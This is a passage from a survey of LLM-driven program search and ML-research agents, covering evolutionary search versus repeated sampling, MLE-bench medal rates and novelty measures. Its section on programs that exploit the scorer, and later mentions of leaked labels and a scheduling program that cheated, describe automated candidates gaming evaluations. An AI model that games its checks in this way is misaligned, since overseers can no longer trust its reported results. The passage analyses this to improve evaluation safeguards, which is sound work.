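A generated classifier still has to learn from its training data, so contamination mostly affects the choice of method. But a language model that has read tutorials on the Iris data could write the 0.8 cm petal-width cut-off for setosa into the program. That program would classify irises well, including ones held out for testing, but be useless for anything else. Human researchers also benefit from knowing the literature. Such knowledge becomes a problem when someone takes the score as evidence that the system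 can invent methods or handle unfamiliar data.

Goldie and colleagues ran their tests before DiscoBench was published, so its tasks could not have been in the models' training data, though many of the datasets could have been. Any such contamination should have helped the agents, which makes their losses to the baseline more convincing. Now that the benchmark is public, the team plans a private version with undisclosed datasets.

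Another defence is to use data that appeared after the model's training ended. The 2025 AIME questions qualify because GPT-4.1 nano's knowledge cutoff is June 2024. The 2024 questions came out before that cutoff, so contamination may account for part of the 5-point fall in the majority vote.

A benchmark can also generate new data on demand. *Generative and reproducible benchmarks for comprehensive evaluation of machine learning classifiers* (Orzechowski and Moore, 2021) provides 40 mathematical functions that turn random numbers into labelled tables. A new random seed produces an unseen table with as many rows as the tester wants. However, the functions are public, and a method that works well on these 40 artificial patterns may not work well on real data such as hospital records.

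### Programs that exploit the scorer

A candidate can also raise its score through a flaw in the scorer. The standard Iris file lists fifty setosas, then fifty versicolors, then fifty virginicas. Suppose a scorer takes every fifth row for testing and keeps those rows in order. A program that labels the first third of them setosa, the next third versicolor and the rest virginica then gets 100% without using any flower measurements. Other programs might read the correct labels from an accessible file, or change the code that calculates accuracy.

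This can happen without any intention to cheat. A search that keeps the highest-scoring program will keep one that exploits a flaw in the scorer if it finds one, and trying more candidates makes finding one more likely. Repeated runs don't expose the problem, because the exploit works every time. Held-out datasets don't expose it either if the scorer has the same flaw on them, as it would on any other file sorted by class.

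The safeguards therefore aim to keep candidates away from the scorer. DiscoGen runs the agent in a sealed container. It creates the files for the final test only after the search has ended, and at that point it also overwrites any changes the agent made to the scoring code. AI4AI-Bench carries over only source code, with no trained weights or saved results, and its evaluator has no connection to the agent's workspace.

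Having candidates output only predictions, which fixed code then scores, also helps. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) does this with DisCo, a system that writes models of how people make choices. Each candidate outputs the probability of every choice, and a separate function measures how well those probabilities fit the data. DisCo also sets aside part of each person's data during the search, which an earlier system, GeCCo, does not. On held-out data, DisCo's final models scored 53 to 59 on a measure of misfit, and GeCCo's valid ones scored 803 to 864. The paper suggests that the split may explain part of this gap but did not test it separately.

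Safeguards can't cover flaws that nobody has thought of, so someone should still read the winning program. In the Iris example, a reader would notice at once that the `predict` step counts the rows and doesn't use the petal measurements.

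## Whether elaborate search beats repeated sampling

Suppose a researcher can generate at most a thousand candidate programs. The simplest plan is to send a language model the same request a thousand times and keep the program with the best score. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and similar systems instead put earlier programs into the prompt and ask for better ones. They use detailed rules to choose those earlier programs, and it is not obvious how much the rules help.

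Much of the evidence comes from mathematical puzzles. In a popular one, a program has to place 26 non-overlapping circles in a square with sides of length 1 to make the sum of their radii as large as possible. The best known total is about 2.636. A scorer can check a finished packing exactly, so lucky scores are much less of a problem than in a search over classifiers.

### The algorithms step by step

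Repeated sampling takes three steps:

1. Send the task description to the language model.
2. Run and score the program that comes back.
3. Do this many times with the same prompt and keep the best program.

Gideoni and colleagues also tested conditioned sampling, which adds a little memory:

1. Draw 20 programs from the task description alone.
2. Run them and drop the ones that crash.
3. Draw 20 more, adding three randomly chosen survivors and their scores to each prompt.
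4. Continue for ten generations, then start again from nothing.

A poor packing is as likely to enter the prompt as a good one. Evolutionary search favours the good ones. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, introduced FunSearch, which works like this:

1. A person writes the scorer and the outline of a program, leaving one function for the system to improve.
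2. The system copies a starting version of that function to several "islands", which are populations that develop separately.
3. It picks an island at random and two functions from it, favouring high scores and short code. The prompt lists the two from worse to better and leaves a blank for the next version.
4. If the new function works, the system stores it on the same island with its score.
5. Every four hours, the system clears the worse half of the islands and restarts each from the best function on a surviving island.

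In one task, items of different sizes arrive one at a time and have to go into as few bins as possible. The usual "best fit" rule puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room. FunSearch's rule does this only when the fit is very tight, which avoids leaving gaps too small to fill. On the largest problems in a standard test collection, best fit used 4.94% more bins than a theoretical minimum and FunSearch's rule used 2.47% more, although the search had used only small problems.

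AlphaEvolve extends the cycle to longer programs in any programming language. It can keep its population varied with islands or with MAP-Elites, which stores the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one (*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, 2026).

Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, aimed to get good results from far fewer programs. Their system chooses a program to edit with a probability proportional to

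$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda(F_i-m)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+N_i},$$

where $F_i$ is the program's score, $m$ is the median score, $\lambda$ sets how strongly scores count, and $N_i$ is the number of programs already made from it. A program with nine offspring gets a tenth of the weight it had with none. ShinkaEvolve also rejects near-copies of existing programs before running them, and sends more requests to whichever of several language models has been producing the largest improvements.

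AIDE, which Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) describe in *AIDE*, arranges its programs as a tree:

1. Write a few independent drafts.
2. If a program crashes, try to repair it, up to a set limit.
3. Otherwise, take the best working program and ask for exactly one change.
4. Store the result and its score as a branch of the program it came from.
5. When the budget runs out, return the best program.

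For the irises, a draft might train a random forest on the petal measurements, and a later change might add the ratio of petal length to width.

The methods differ greatly in what they spend:

| Method and task | Programs | Time and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling, one mathematical problem | up to 2,000 | 1–3 hours, $20 |
| Conditioned sampling, one mathematical problem | up to 1,200 | 1–3 hours, $20 |
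| ShinkaEvolve, one mathematical problem | 500–800 | about 10 hours, $20 |
| ShinkaEvolve, original circle-packing run | 150 | about $12 |
| FunSearch, main results | about 1,000,000 | 15 model samplers, 150 processors for scoring |
| AIDE, one machine-learning competition | no fixed number | 24 hours |

(Gideoni and colleagues drew some extra samples to estimate uncertainty, but their main comparison counts only the first $20 worth.)

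Evolutionary systems also use more tokens per candidate program than independent sampling does, because the prompt has to include earlier programs. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) reports 16,000 to 39,000 tokens per candidate for three such systems, against 4,000 to 6,000 for an independent sample.

### When it pays to build on earlier programs

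Suppose a good packing program needs four separate improvements, and the language model has a one-in-ten chance of getting each one right. An independent sample has to get all four right together, which happens about once in 10,000 samples. A search that keeps each improvement it finds needs about ten edits per improvement, or 40 in total. Even if an edit takes as much compute as six independent samples, the search needs only about one-fortieth of the compute.

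With a better language model, independent sampling can beat search. If each improvement has a one-in-two chance, independent sampling needs about 16 draws. The search needs about eight edits, which use the same budget as 48 draws. Search therefore helps most when a solution takes many steps, each step raises the score, and the model rarely manages several steps at once.

FunSearch probably benefited from such conditions. It used a fast language model from 2023, and only four of its 140 runs on the hardest puzzle found the record solution. Lange and colleagues also found that search helped. On circle packing, generating every program from the same starting point gave the worst results of the methods they compared. Always editing the best program worked well at first but soon stalled, while ShinkaEvolve's weighted choice of which program to edit kept producing better results.

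In more recent runs, the best program is often only a few edits away from the starting program. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 121 runs of 100 rounds each, across four evolutionary systems. The median number of edits between the starting program and the winner was six on mathematical problems and four on programming-contest problems.

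### Twenty dollars per problem

Gideoni and colleagues compared repeated sampling, conditioned sampling and ShinkaEvolve on nine mathematical problems. All three methods used the same prompts and language models from the Gemini 2.5 family, with a budget of $20 per problem. Seven of the problems are shown here, with AlphaEvolve's results for reference, although AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget.

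| Problem | Record before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Repeated sampling | Conditioned sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing (higher is better) | 2.634 | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Heilbronn triangles (higher) | 0.036 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1447 | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Spheres touching a central sphere in 11 dimensions (higher) | 592 | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
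| Erdős' minimum overlap (lower) | 0.3809 | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Even spacing of 16 points (lower) | 12.890 | 12.8893 | 12.8892 | 12.8892 | 12.8892 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

Across all nine problems, repeated sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two, tied it on two and lost on five. Conditioned sampling beat it on four, tied it on two and lost on three. Both of repeated sampling's wins came on problems where all three methods fell well short of the old record. Conditioned sampling looks about as good as ShinkaEvolve, and repeated sampling looks somewhat worse, but ShinkaEvolve was run only once per problem.

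With 50 programs per method, both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming-contest problems. Repeated sampling roughly tied with ShinkaEvolve on the agent scaffolds described earlier.

Each method had 24 hours and one GPU for each of ten Kaggle machine-learning competitions. Conditioned sampling beat AIDE in six and repeated sampling beat it in two. The baselines needed an extra debugging step because first attempts almost never ran. Conditioned sampling could therefore use both error messages and earlier programs, so its results are better evidence for a simple form of search than for independent sampling.

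### How people set up the problem

The uncertainty inequality concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mixture of waves. Under certain conditions, the two cannot both stay non-negative from very close to zero onward, and the puzzle is to find how close to zero this can begin. All the methods lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521 by adjusting four coefficients.

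Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight coefficients and rescaled the formula to avoid numerical errors. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines all reached 0.3482. The new formulation improved the bound about twenty times as much as the search had. When Gideoni and colleagues instead narrowed a problem, for example by limiting the radius of each circle to 0.1, the three methods again reached the same result.

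A narrower search can also help if people choose the restriction well. FunSearch's first result on the cap set problem, a puzzle about avoiding certain patterns in sets of points, raised a lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. Romera-Paredes and colleagues then read the winning program, noticed a symmetry in how it treated the coordinates, and searched only for symmetric solutions, which raised the bound to 2.2202.

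*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

Hints in the prompt also affect results. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes the best known total and suggestions such as placing circles at the corners. The system found its published packing in three of three runs with these hints and in one of three without them. The same prompt made both baselines slightly worse. If two systems use different prompts, a difference in their results could easily come from the hints rather than the search.

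### The scientific method as a search procedure

*The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) introduces an agent that had to follow the scientific method. For each candidate, the agent wrote down a hypothesis and predicted the score, wrote and tested the code, then explained any difference between the prediction and the result. When progress stalled, a second agent received a challenge to a common assumption and an idea from an unrelated field, such as architecture.

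The task was to find DNA motifs, the short patterns that particular proteins attach to. An algorithm receives about 200 stretches of DNA where a protein was attached and must find the pattern they share. The test measures how well that pattern distinguishes those stretches from shuffled DNA. Across 132 proteins, the generated algorithm, DALE, had an average ROC AUC of 0.842, against 0.803 for the standard tool, STREME. Excluding the 15 proteins used to guide the search did not change DALE's lead.

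DALE also beat STREME, 0.891 to 0.863, in a more realistic test against ordinary stretches of the genome. But MEME, an older and much slower tool, scored 0.881, so DALE led the strongest baseline by only 0.010.

Smith then ran a preregistered ablation study to test which parts of the procedure had helped. The study ran ten variants of the loop ten times each, scoring at most 15 programs per run. The baseline was the expected best score among 15 programs sampled independently from the same language model, GLM-4.7.

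| Method | Average best score after 15 programs |
|---|---|
| Loop with a minimal prompt | 0.890 |
| Loop without the scientific method | 0.846 |
| Independent draws | 0.846 |
| Loop with the full scientific method | 0.794 |

Seven of the ten variants failed to beat independent draws. The full system did clearly worse than the draws and used 111 million tokens per run, against about 15 million for 15 draws. Most of the extra tokens went to rereading its own records. In the variants that made predictions, the score fell inside the predicted range only 32% to 61% of the time. When it fell outside, the agent had usually been too optimistic, and the predictions did not improve with practice.

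The minimal loop is an exception. Its prompt contained only the problem, the required interface, the baseline and the last attempt. It clearly beat the independent draws and used fewer tokens per program. So seeing an earlier program helped, while the notes and worksheets seem to have hurt the results.

This advantage did not carry over to held-out data. On 53 proteins not used in the search, the best program from the minimal loop scored 0.874, the best independent draw 0.876 and the best program from the full system 0.877. Smith found these programs by scoring hundreds of candidates on the held-out data, so the figures are subject to selection bias. Each method produced a good program at some point, but its search score might not have identified that program. In one run, the held-out score rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699 while the search score kept rising.

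The study covers one task and one language model. Smith also added the minimal loop after the study had begun, so it is more important to retest the loop's success than the full system's failure.

### Counting tokens instead of programs

Papers on evolutionary search usually let every method generate the same number of programs. Oved and colleagues argue that this is unfair to independent sampling, because its programs cost about a sixth as much. They compared 600 recorded runs of three evolutionary systems on five tasks, all using GPT-5 mini, against thousands of independent samples at equal token cost.

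Evolution did no more than 5% better than repeated sampling in 12 of the 15 pairings of a system with a task, and slightly worse in one of those 12. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, it did 23% to 28% better. The goal of that problem is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible, and small edits to a good program kept improving the result.

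Excluding programs that cheated changed one result far more than counting tokens did. In a scheduling task, evolution appeared to do five times as well as sampling because the scorer accepted a winning program that scheduled only three of 300 transactions. When Oved and colleagues required programs to schedule every transaction, evolution's lead fell to 2%.

With the cheating programs removed from that task, evolution's average lead was about 9% at equal numbers of programs and 7% at equal tokens. Equal tokens give sampling six times as many draws, but this helps little because the best score rises slowly with the number of draws, as in the earlier calculation of selection bias. Equal token budgets make the comparison fairer, but sampling still trails search on a problem like Heilbronn.

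The limited supply of independent samples also capped the budgets in the comparison. At the cap, repeated sampling had nearly stopped improving on most tasks while evolution was still improving, so larger budgets would probably favour evolution.

Pelleriti and colleagues' records suggest that evolutionary systems could use their tokens better. About 30% of the lines of code the language models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same run. Some of these additions may have sensibly reversed a bad change, but the pattern appeared in nearly every run. Most rounds went into branches that did not lead to the final winner. The models most often changed numerical settings, although edits that improved efficiency or changed a program's structure were more likely to raise the score.

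### Keeping only the best program

Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, propose a method between repeated sampling and full evolutionary search:

1. Start with one program.
2. Draw 64 or 512 independent edits of it.
3. Score them all. If the best edit is at least as good as the current program, it becomes the current program.
4. Repeat.

Beck and colleagues compared Hill Sampling with repeated sampling, using the same number of model replies for each. Hill Sampling did better on circle packing and reached the best single result on Erdős' minimum overlap problem, but the two methods showed no clear difference on sums and differences of sets. They also tried adding archives, diversity rules and ways of combining programs, and found them unnecessary.

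With a small open-weight model, Hill Sampling found a circle packing with a total of 2.635983085 in under five hours on eight H100 GPUs. This total beat the best published one by about three parts in a billion. Hill Sampling also improved slightly on AlphaEvolve's result for the overlap problem, though another published method had done better.

They criticise Gideoni and colleagues' baselines for falling short of the evolutionary systems on these three problems. The baselines do trail the better of AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on each problem, but conditioned sampling beat AlphaEvolve on circle packing, and both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on sums and differences of sets. On that last problem, Hill Sampling's best result was 1.1095, below the 1.1237 that Gideoni and colleagues got from repeated sampling with a stronger language model.

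Lange and colleagues found that a search that always edits the best program soon stalls. They made one edit at a time, whereas Hill Sampling tries up to 512 before moving on, which may make it less likely to get stuck. Trying that many edits also takes a lot of computation when scoring is slow. Hill Sampling's record packing took 14 rounds, or about 7,200 programs, while ShinkaEvolve needed only 150 programs to reach almost the same total, with the help of its hints and stronger language models. Scoring a packing takes seconds, but if every candidate had to train a large neural network, choosing carefully what to try next could save far more computation than the extra tokens use.

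*CodeEvolve* (2025) compares elaborate systems with one another and reports that its own beat both OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems with matched budgets. This suggests that the details of a search can matter, but the evidence for using one earlier program is stronger than the evidence for most of the other search components.

### Whether the language model only recalls

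The ablation doesn't establish Smith's conclusion that language-model agents "do not reason their way past what training placed in the weights". It compares several ways of using the same language model, and a model that could invent a good algorithm in a single attempt would also make search look unnecessary. Each independent attempt used about a million tokens, which leaves plenty of room for reasoning.

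The held-out scores may also be similar because the DNA data are too noisy for any motif to score much above 0.88. In that case, recall, reasoning and search would all end up near that figure.

The mathematical problems offer a better test because the records are public. Gemini 2.5's training data end in January 2025, months before AlphaEvolve's results appeared, so the model could hardly have recalled those answers. Repeated sampling still beat the earlier records for the uncertainty inequality and for spacing 16 points. It tied with ShinkaEvolve on both, so the more elaborate search gave no advantage on either problem.

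Even when a language model produces a new solution, the method may come from its training data. Gideoni and colleagues let each program run for up to five minutes, which is long enough for a standard optimisation routine to find new numerical solutions. Romera-Paredes and colleagues argue that beating a record on an open problem shows that a discovery is new. This is convincing for the solution itself, but it doesn't establish that the technique is new.

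It is harder to judge whether a learning algorithm is new, because a higher score on a dataset may only mean that nobody had tried a known method on it, so someone has to compare the program with the literature. DALE's basic steps, counting short DNA sequences and refining the promising ones statistically, are standard. Smith found no precedent among existing tools for DALE's two rules for choosing starting patterns or its method of ranking the results, so DALE seems to be a new combination of mostly familiar parts.

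## Agents and human competitors on Kaggle tasks, and whether novelty helps

Smith had to compare DALE with existing tools one by one to judge whether it was new. Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, has a much fuller record of what people have tried on some problems. For each competition, it publishes a dataset and a scoring rule, and teams often spend weeks or months trying to make the best predictions. Many of them share their code as public notebooks. Researchers can therefore check how an agent's solution would have ranked and how closely it resembles what people wrote for the same problem.

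### What a medal measures

Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) built the benchmark *MLE-bench* from 75 past Kaggle competitions. The tasks include recognising diseased leaves, grading essays and predicting taxi fares. An agent gets the competition's description and data and normally has 24 hours. Kaggle often keeps the test labels private, so in those cases the team usually set aside a tenth of the public training data as a new test set. The agent can check that its predictions file has the right format, but the check doesn't return a score.

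The scorer then works out where the predictions would have ranked on the human leaderboard and awards medals by Kaggle's rules.

| Teams in the competition | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 100 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10% |
| 100–249 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10 |
| 250–999 | top 100 | top 50 | top 10, plus 0.2% of teams |
| 1,000 or more | top 10% | top 5% | top 10, plus 0.2% of teams |

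*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) lists the rank needed for gold in several tasks. An iceberg-recognition contest had 3,330 teams, so gold required 16th place or better, and bronze would have required 333rd or better. A contest on detecting insults had only 50 teams, and fifth place was enough for gold.

The scorer grades only the predictions. A medal in the leaf competition might come from choosing a good pretrained network, cleaning up the labels, averaging five models, or all of these. An agent can also use networks that didn't exist when the human teams competed. But a new loss function that lifted a poor solution from the bottom of the leaderboard to the middle would earn no medal. The medal rate, the share of attempts that win any medal, therefore measures skill at building complete solutions and gives very little evidence about whether any part of a solution is a new algorithm.

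Medals are also a coarse measure. In an experiment in *MLE-World* (2026), the AIDE agent won gold in 11.8% of its runs and a rival agent in 5.9%, although the rival ranked about 10 percentile points higher on average. AIDE won only three more golds than the rival, and one task produced more than half of all the golds in the experiment.

### From 17% to 76%

In 2024, Chan and colleagues got the best results from OpenAI's o1-preview running in the agent program AIDE, which won medals in 16.9% of attempts. The agent program mattered a lot, as GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of attempts with AIDE but in 4.4% and 0.8% with two general-purpose programs. With AIDE, o1-preview won a medal in 34.1% of competitions when it had eight attempts at each.

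Agents now win medals on most of the Kaggle tasks. In *Pro² Agent*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) compare their system with others, including AIBuildAI, which divides the work among a hierarchy of agents, and AIBuildAI's successor, which adds a growing knowledge base. *MLEvolve* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2026) and *ScienceFlow* (2026) describe two more systems.

| Agent | Language model | Time and hardware | Medal rate |
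|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE (2024) | o1-preview | 24 hours, one A10 | 16.9% |
| AIBuildAI | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 hours, one A100 | 63.1% |
| MLEvolve | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 hours, one H200 | 65.3% |
| ScienceFlow | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24 hours, up to two GPUs | 70.2% |
| AIBuildAI-2 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 hours, one A100 | 70.7% |
| Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro | 24 hours, one A100 | 70.7% |
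| Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro | 48 hours, one A100 | 76.0% |

The newer agents used better language models and much faster GPUs than AIDE did in 2024, so the table doesn't show how much the agent designs contributed. Chen and colleagues ran Pro² Agent once at each time limit and got 53 medals in 24 hours and 57 in 48. Judging by the spread between repeated runs of other agents, a rerun could easily differ by a medal or two. The ranking also depends on the measure. An earlier agent, MARS+, won medals on only 62.7% of tasks but took gold on 33.8%, compared with 25.3% for Pro² Agent in its 48-hour run.

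ScienceFlow won most of its medals in the first four hours. Counting the best of three runs, it had medals on 35 of the 75 tasks by then and on 54 by the end.

The official leaderboard, on the benchmark's code page *mle bench*, had older results as of April 2026. An agent called Disarray led with 77.8%, but its developers acknowledged using leaked test labels. The best entries not marked as using leaked labels scored 61.3%. The page lists four competitions whose files reveal some or all of the answers. In one, the task is to predict whether a stranger will grant an online request for a free pizza, and a column with the giver's username shows the outcome. Together, the four competitions can add 5.3 percentage points to an agent's medal rate, as much as Pro² Agent gained from its second day.

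Li, Murtadha and colleagues (2026) report an even higher figure, 80.0%, in *Praxist*. However, for each task they counted the attempt with the highest official grade among those that passed an integrity check. This is selection on the test set, and the jump from 16.9% to 34.1% for o1-preview shows how much that can add. Li and colleagues do not compare their result with the public leaderboard.

The baseline may be more informative. Claude Code, a general coding agent, won medals on 73.3% of tasks using Claude Opus 4.8 and no special search system, although it could run up to eight experiments at once on H100 GPUs. On the 70 tasks where both systems had a score, Claude Code scored better on 36 and Praxist on 33. Praxist won more medals because more of its scores reached a medal threshold.

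### Search policies and the edits they can use

An agent that searches over programs needs a policy for choosing which earlier program to work on and a set of operators, which are the kinds of edits it can make. AIDE's operators, for example, draft, repair and improve programs. If the only "improve" operator adjusts a random forest's settings, even the best policy will only lead to a well-tuned random forest, and the agent will not discover that logistic regression works better on the iris data.

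Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, tested this with AIRA-dojo, a system that lets researchers vary the operators and the search policy separately. They combined different operator sets with three policies: greedy search, which always extends the best program; evolutionary search; and Monte Carlo tree search, which also explores less-visited branches. Performance depended on the combination, so neither part could be judged alone. The best pairing raised the medal rate on the 22 easiest tasks, known as MLE-bench Lite, from 39.6% to 47.7%.

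*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much of the same team, reports that advanced search policies did not do significantly better than greedy search with the original operators. Each operator sent the language model a fixed prompt and got one reply, which left little room to investigate a problem. Noisy scores may also have hidden a real difference between policies. In the earlier experiments, picking the final program by its test score instead of its validation score would have raised medal rates by 9 to 13 points, so the agents often had a better program than the one they submitted.

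AIRA2 replaces the fixed operators with agents that can look at the data, run small experiments and debug their own code. It also reserves a tenth of the labelled data to guide the search and another tenth to make the final choice, and hides both sets of labels from the agents. In 24 hours, it beat an average of 81.5% of human entries on 30 of the tasks, compared with 72.7% for the strongest earlier agent. But AIRA2 used eight GPUs, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new operators.

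MLEvolve changes both the search policy and the operators. Its policy starts with many branches and gradually concentrates on the best ones. When a branch stalls, one operator shows the language model strong programs from other branches. Another operator separates deciding what to change from writing the code, so that a small improvement doesn't require a full rewrite. On the 22 tasks of MLE-bench Lite, removing either the new search method or the system's memory lowered the medal rate from 81.8% to 68.2%, a difference of three medals. Removing the flexible code editing lowered it to 72.7%, a difference of two medals.

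The choice of language model can matter as much as either part. When *MARS* (2026) reran AIRA-dojo with Gemini 3 Pro instead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, AIRA-dojo's medal rate rose from 20.0% to 31.1%, apparently on the 15 hardest tasks.

### Novel solutions with few medals

Competitors can win a medal without a new idea, but new ideas might still help. Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026) examined this in *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, using ten MLE-bench competitions that each had between 877 and 3,747 scored public notebooks. They ran AIDE with GPT-5 and with Qwen3-32B, a smaller open-weight model, eight times per competition. They also ran AIRA-dojo with Qwen3-32B. Each run had eight hours and produced at most ten working solutions.

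The study measures two kinds of novelty that the philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished. A solution can be new relative to the agent's own earlier attempts, or new relative to everything people are known to have tried. GPT-5 scored each kind from 0 to 4. On the first scale, changing a learning rate scores 0, switching from one model to a cross-validated ensemble 2, and reframing the whole problem 4.

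To measure how novel each solution was relative to human work, a program summarised the solution, found the most similar human notebooks, and gave only those to GPT-5 for comparison, because comparing it with thousands of notebooks would take too long.

| Solutions | Average novelty relative to human notebooks |
|---|---|
| Human, bronze level | 0.29 |
| Human, silver level | 0.52 |
| Human, gold level | 0.74 |
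| Qwen3-32B with AIRA-dojo | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-32B with AIDE | 0.84 |
| GPT-5 with AIDE | 1.42 |
| Agents' solutions to a different competition | 2.39 |

GPT-5's solutions were nearly twice as novel as those of the gold medallists, but only 21% of its runs earned a medal. Qwen3-32B with AIDE earned a medal in 11% of its runs.

The last row is a check on what the novelty score means. Bhushan and colleagues took solutions that agents had written for another competition with a different type of data, such as text instead of images, and compared them with the notebooks for the wrong task. These solutions scored 2.39, although they were useless for that task. GPT-5's real solutions scored well below that, so they were not just random departures from the human ones. But a solution can also score high on novelty because it is unsuitable, and GPT-5's average score is about two fifths of the way from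 the gold medallists' score to that of the wrong-task solutions.

The human scores are probably lower than the original winners' would be. The medal-level notebooks in the comparison were written after each competition ended, when their writers could read about the winning methods and had good reason to reuse them. GPT-5's score of 1.42 therefore doesn't show that the model is more inventive than the winners.

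It is also unclear how well the judge measures this kind of novelty. Three trained annotators labelled 300 solutions, and GPT-5's scores correlated with theirs at 0.73, which is good for such a subjective question. But the annotators rated novelty relative to the agent's earlier attempts. Nobody validated in the same way the comparison with human notebooks, which the figures in the table depend on.

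Bhushan and colleagues then tested whether novelty and improvement went together. They put each competition's scores on a common scale,

$$\text{impact} = \frac{S - S_{\text{sample}}}{S_{\text{top}} - S_{\text{sample}}},$$

where $S$ is the solution's score, $S_{\text{sample}}$ is the score of the example file that comes with the competition, and $S_{\text{top}}$ is the best human score. For GPT-5, the correlation between the change in impact from one solution to the next and the change in novelty was −0.02. This again concerns novelty relative to the agent's own attempts. For human competitors it was −0.11, also very weak.

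New ideas may still be useful despite the near-zero correlation, because a new approach often scores badly at first and improves only after tuning, which a comparison of consecutive attempts would miss. The study offers some evidence against this explanation. Bhushan and colleagues picked out 92 solutions that were among the most novel relative to people's but had some of the lowest impact. In 87% of cases the agent went on refining the same approach, and the median change in impact was zero. In one run on a leaf-disease task, GPT-5 found a highly unusual approach by its fourth solution, then got the same accuracy six times in a row. Still, ten solutions may be too few to develop a difficult idea.

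The search policy made little difference to novelty or impact. With Qwen3-32B on three of the competitions, the greedy, evolutionary and tree-search versions of AIRA-dojo reached similar levels of both within a few solutions. This agrees with the earlier finding that a better search policy adds little if the operators stay the same.

GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B both date from 2025, so the 21% is a poor guide to what agents can do now. Even GPT-5 won medals on 35% of the full benchmark with a different agent program, R&D-Agent. Newer agents win medals far more often, but the increase could come from more useful new ideas or from better use of old ones.

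Chen and colleagues' results favour the second explanation. Before writing a full solution, Pro² Agent examines the data for likely difficulties and searches papers and the web for known remedies. On MLE-bench Lite, its first complete solution won a medal 57.6% of the time, before the agent had used any scores to improve it. The same language models won 12.1% when they started coding straight away, and 28.8% when they searched for methods without first diagnosing the problem. Agents seem to gain a great deal from finding the right existing method. (MLE-bench forbids agents to view solutions to its competitions online, which is harder to guarantee when they can search the web.)

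### What would count as a new algorithm

Bhushan and colleagues acknowledge that the study's measure of novelty covers only notebooks for the same competition. A technique that is routine in speech recognition would count as new if nobody had tried it on leaf photographs. Researchers would need a stricter standard to show that an agent has invented an algorithm, and the tests required would depend on what they claim is new.

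The weakest claim of novelty is that the code is new. Chan and colleagues tested this with a plagiarism detector that compared each submission with the top 50 notebooks from its competition and flagged any with a similarity above 60%. They found no plagiarism in the medal-winning submissions. They also disguised the competition descriptions, and GPT-4o's medal rate barely changed, from 8.5% to 8.4%, which suggests that it was not reproducing solutions to competitions it recognised. Neither test detects an existing method written in new code. OMEGA's top entry would probably pass both, although it uses stacking, an existing method.

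A stronger claim is that the agent combined known parts in a new way. Checking this requires searching the literature by what the combination computes, since a language model can give a standard method a new name. If the search finds nothing, the combination should still have to beat its best single part and an ordinary ensemble of the same parts, with equal tuning, on held-out datasets. If it doesn't, it may be new only because nobody had a reason to try it.

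The strongest claim is that the algorithm behaves in a way no existing method does. The cheapest test of this is algebra, which was enough to show that DirectionalForest's directions leave a tree's possible splits unchanged. Where algebra is too hard, a researcher can train the new classifier $f$ and a known one $g$ on the same rows and measure how often their predictions differ on $n$ test rows:

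$$D(f,g) = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : f(x_i) \neq g(x_i)\}.$$

This number needs a comparison, because two runs of the same random forest also differ. Suppose that two forests with different seeds disagree on 30 of 1,000 rows. A new classifier that disagrees with each of them on about 30 rows behaves like a third forest. If it disagrees on 90, the researcher should next try to imitate it by changing the forest's settings, and then repeat the test with other known methods. Only a difference that remains after these tests is evidence of new behaviour. A bug can also produce such a difference, so the classifier has to predict well too.

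Scores alone can't settle the question either way. Du and colleagues report that MLEvolve got the best result on 11 of 15 mathematical problems, including the Heilbronn triangle problem, where it beat AlphaEvolve in the sixteenth decimal place. The two systems almost certainly found the same arrangement of points, or its mirror image, and rounding could explain the difference.

Even a clearly new component may contribute nothing to the score. The usual test is to remove it, retune what remains, and run both versions several times on held-out datasets. Replacing the component with a dummy often helps too. For example, one forest uses the estimated dimensionality of each tree's sample to choose how many columns that tree gets. A researcher could keep the same column counts but shuffle them among the trees. If accuracy stayed the same, varying the counts might be useful, but estimating the dimensionality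 would not be.

In Li and colleagues' work on a simulated rocket, Praxist improved a landing controller until it succeeded in all 12,288 test landings, up from 4% at the start. Several earlier changes produced this improvement, before Praxist added the newest method in the final controller, which divides the steering between the engine and the fins. The version without that method had already landed every time, and a test with the method switched off showed that it only made the landings gentler.

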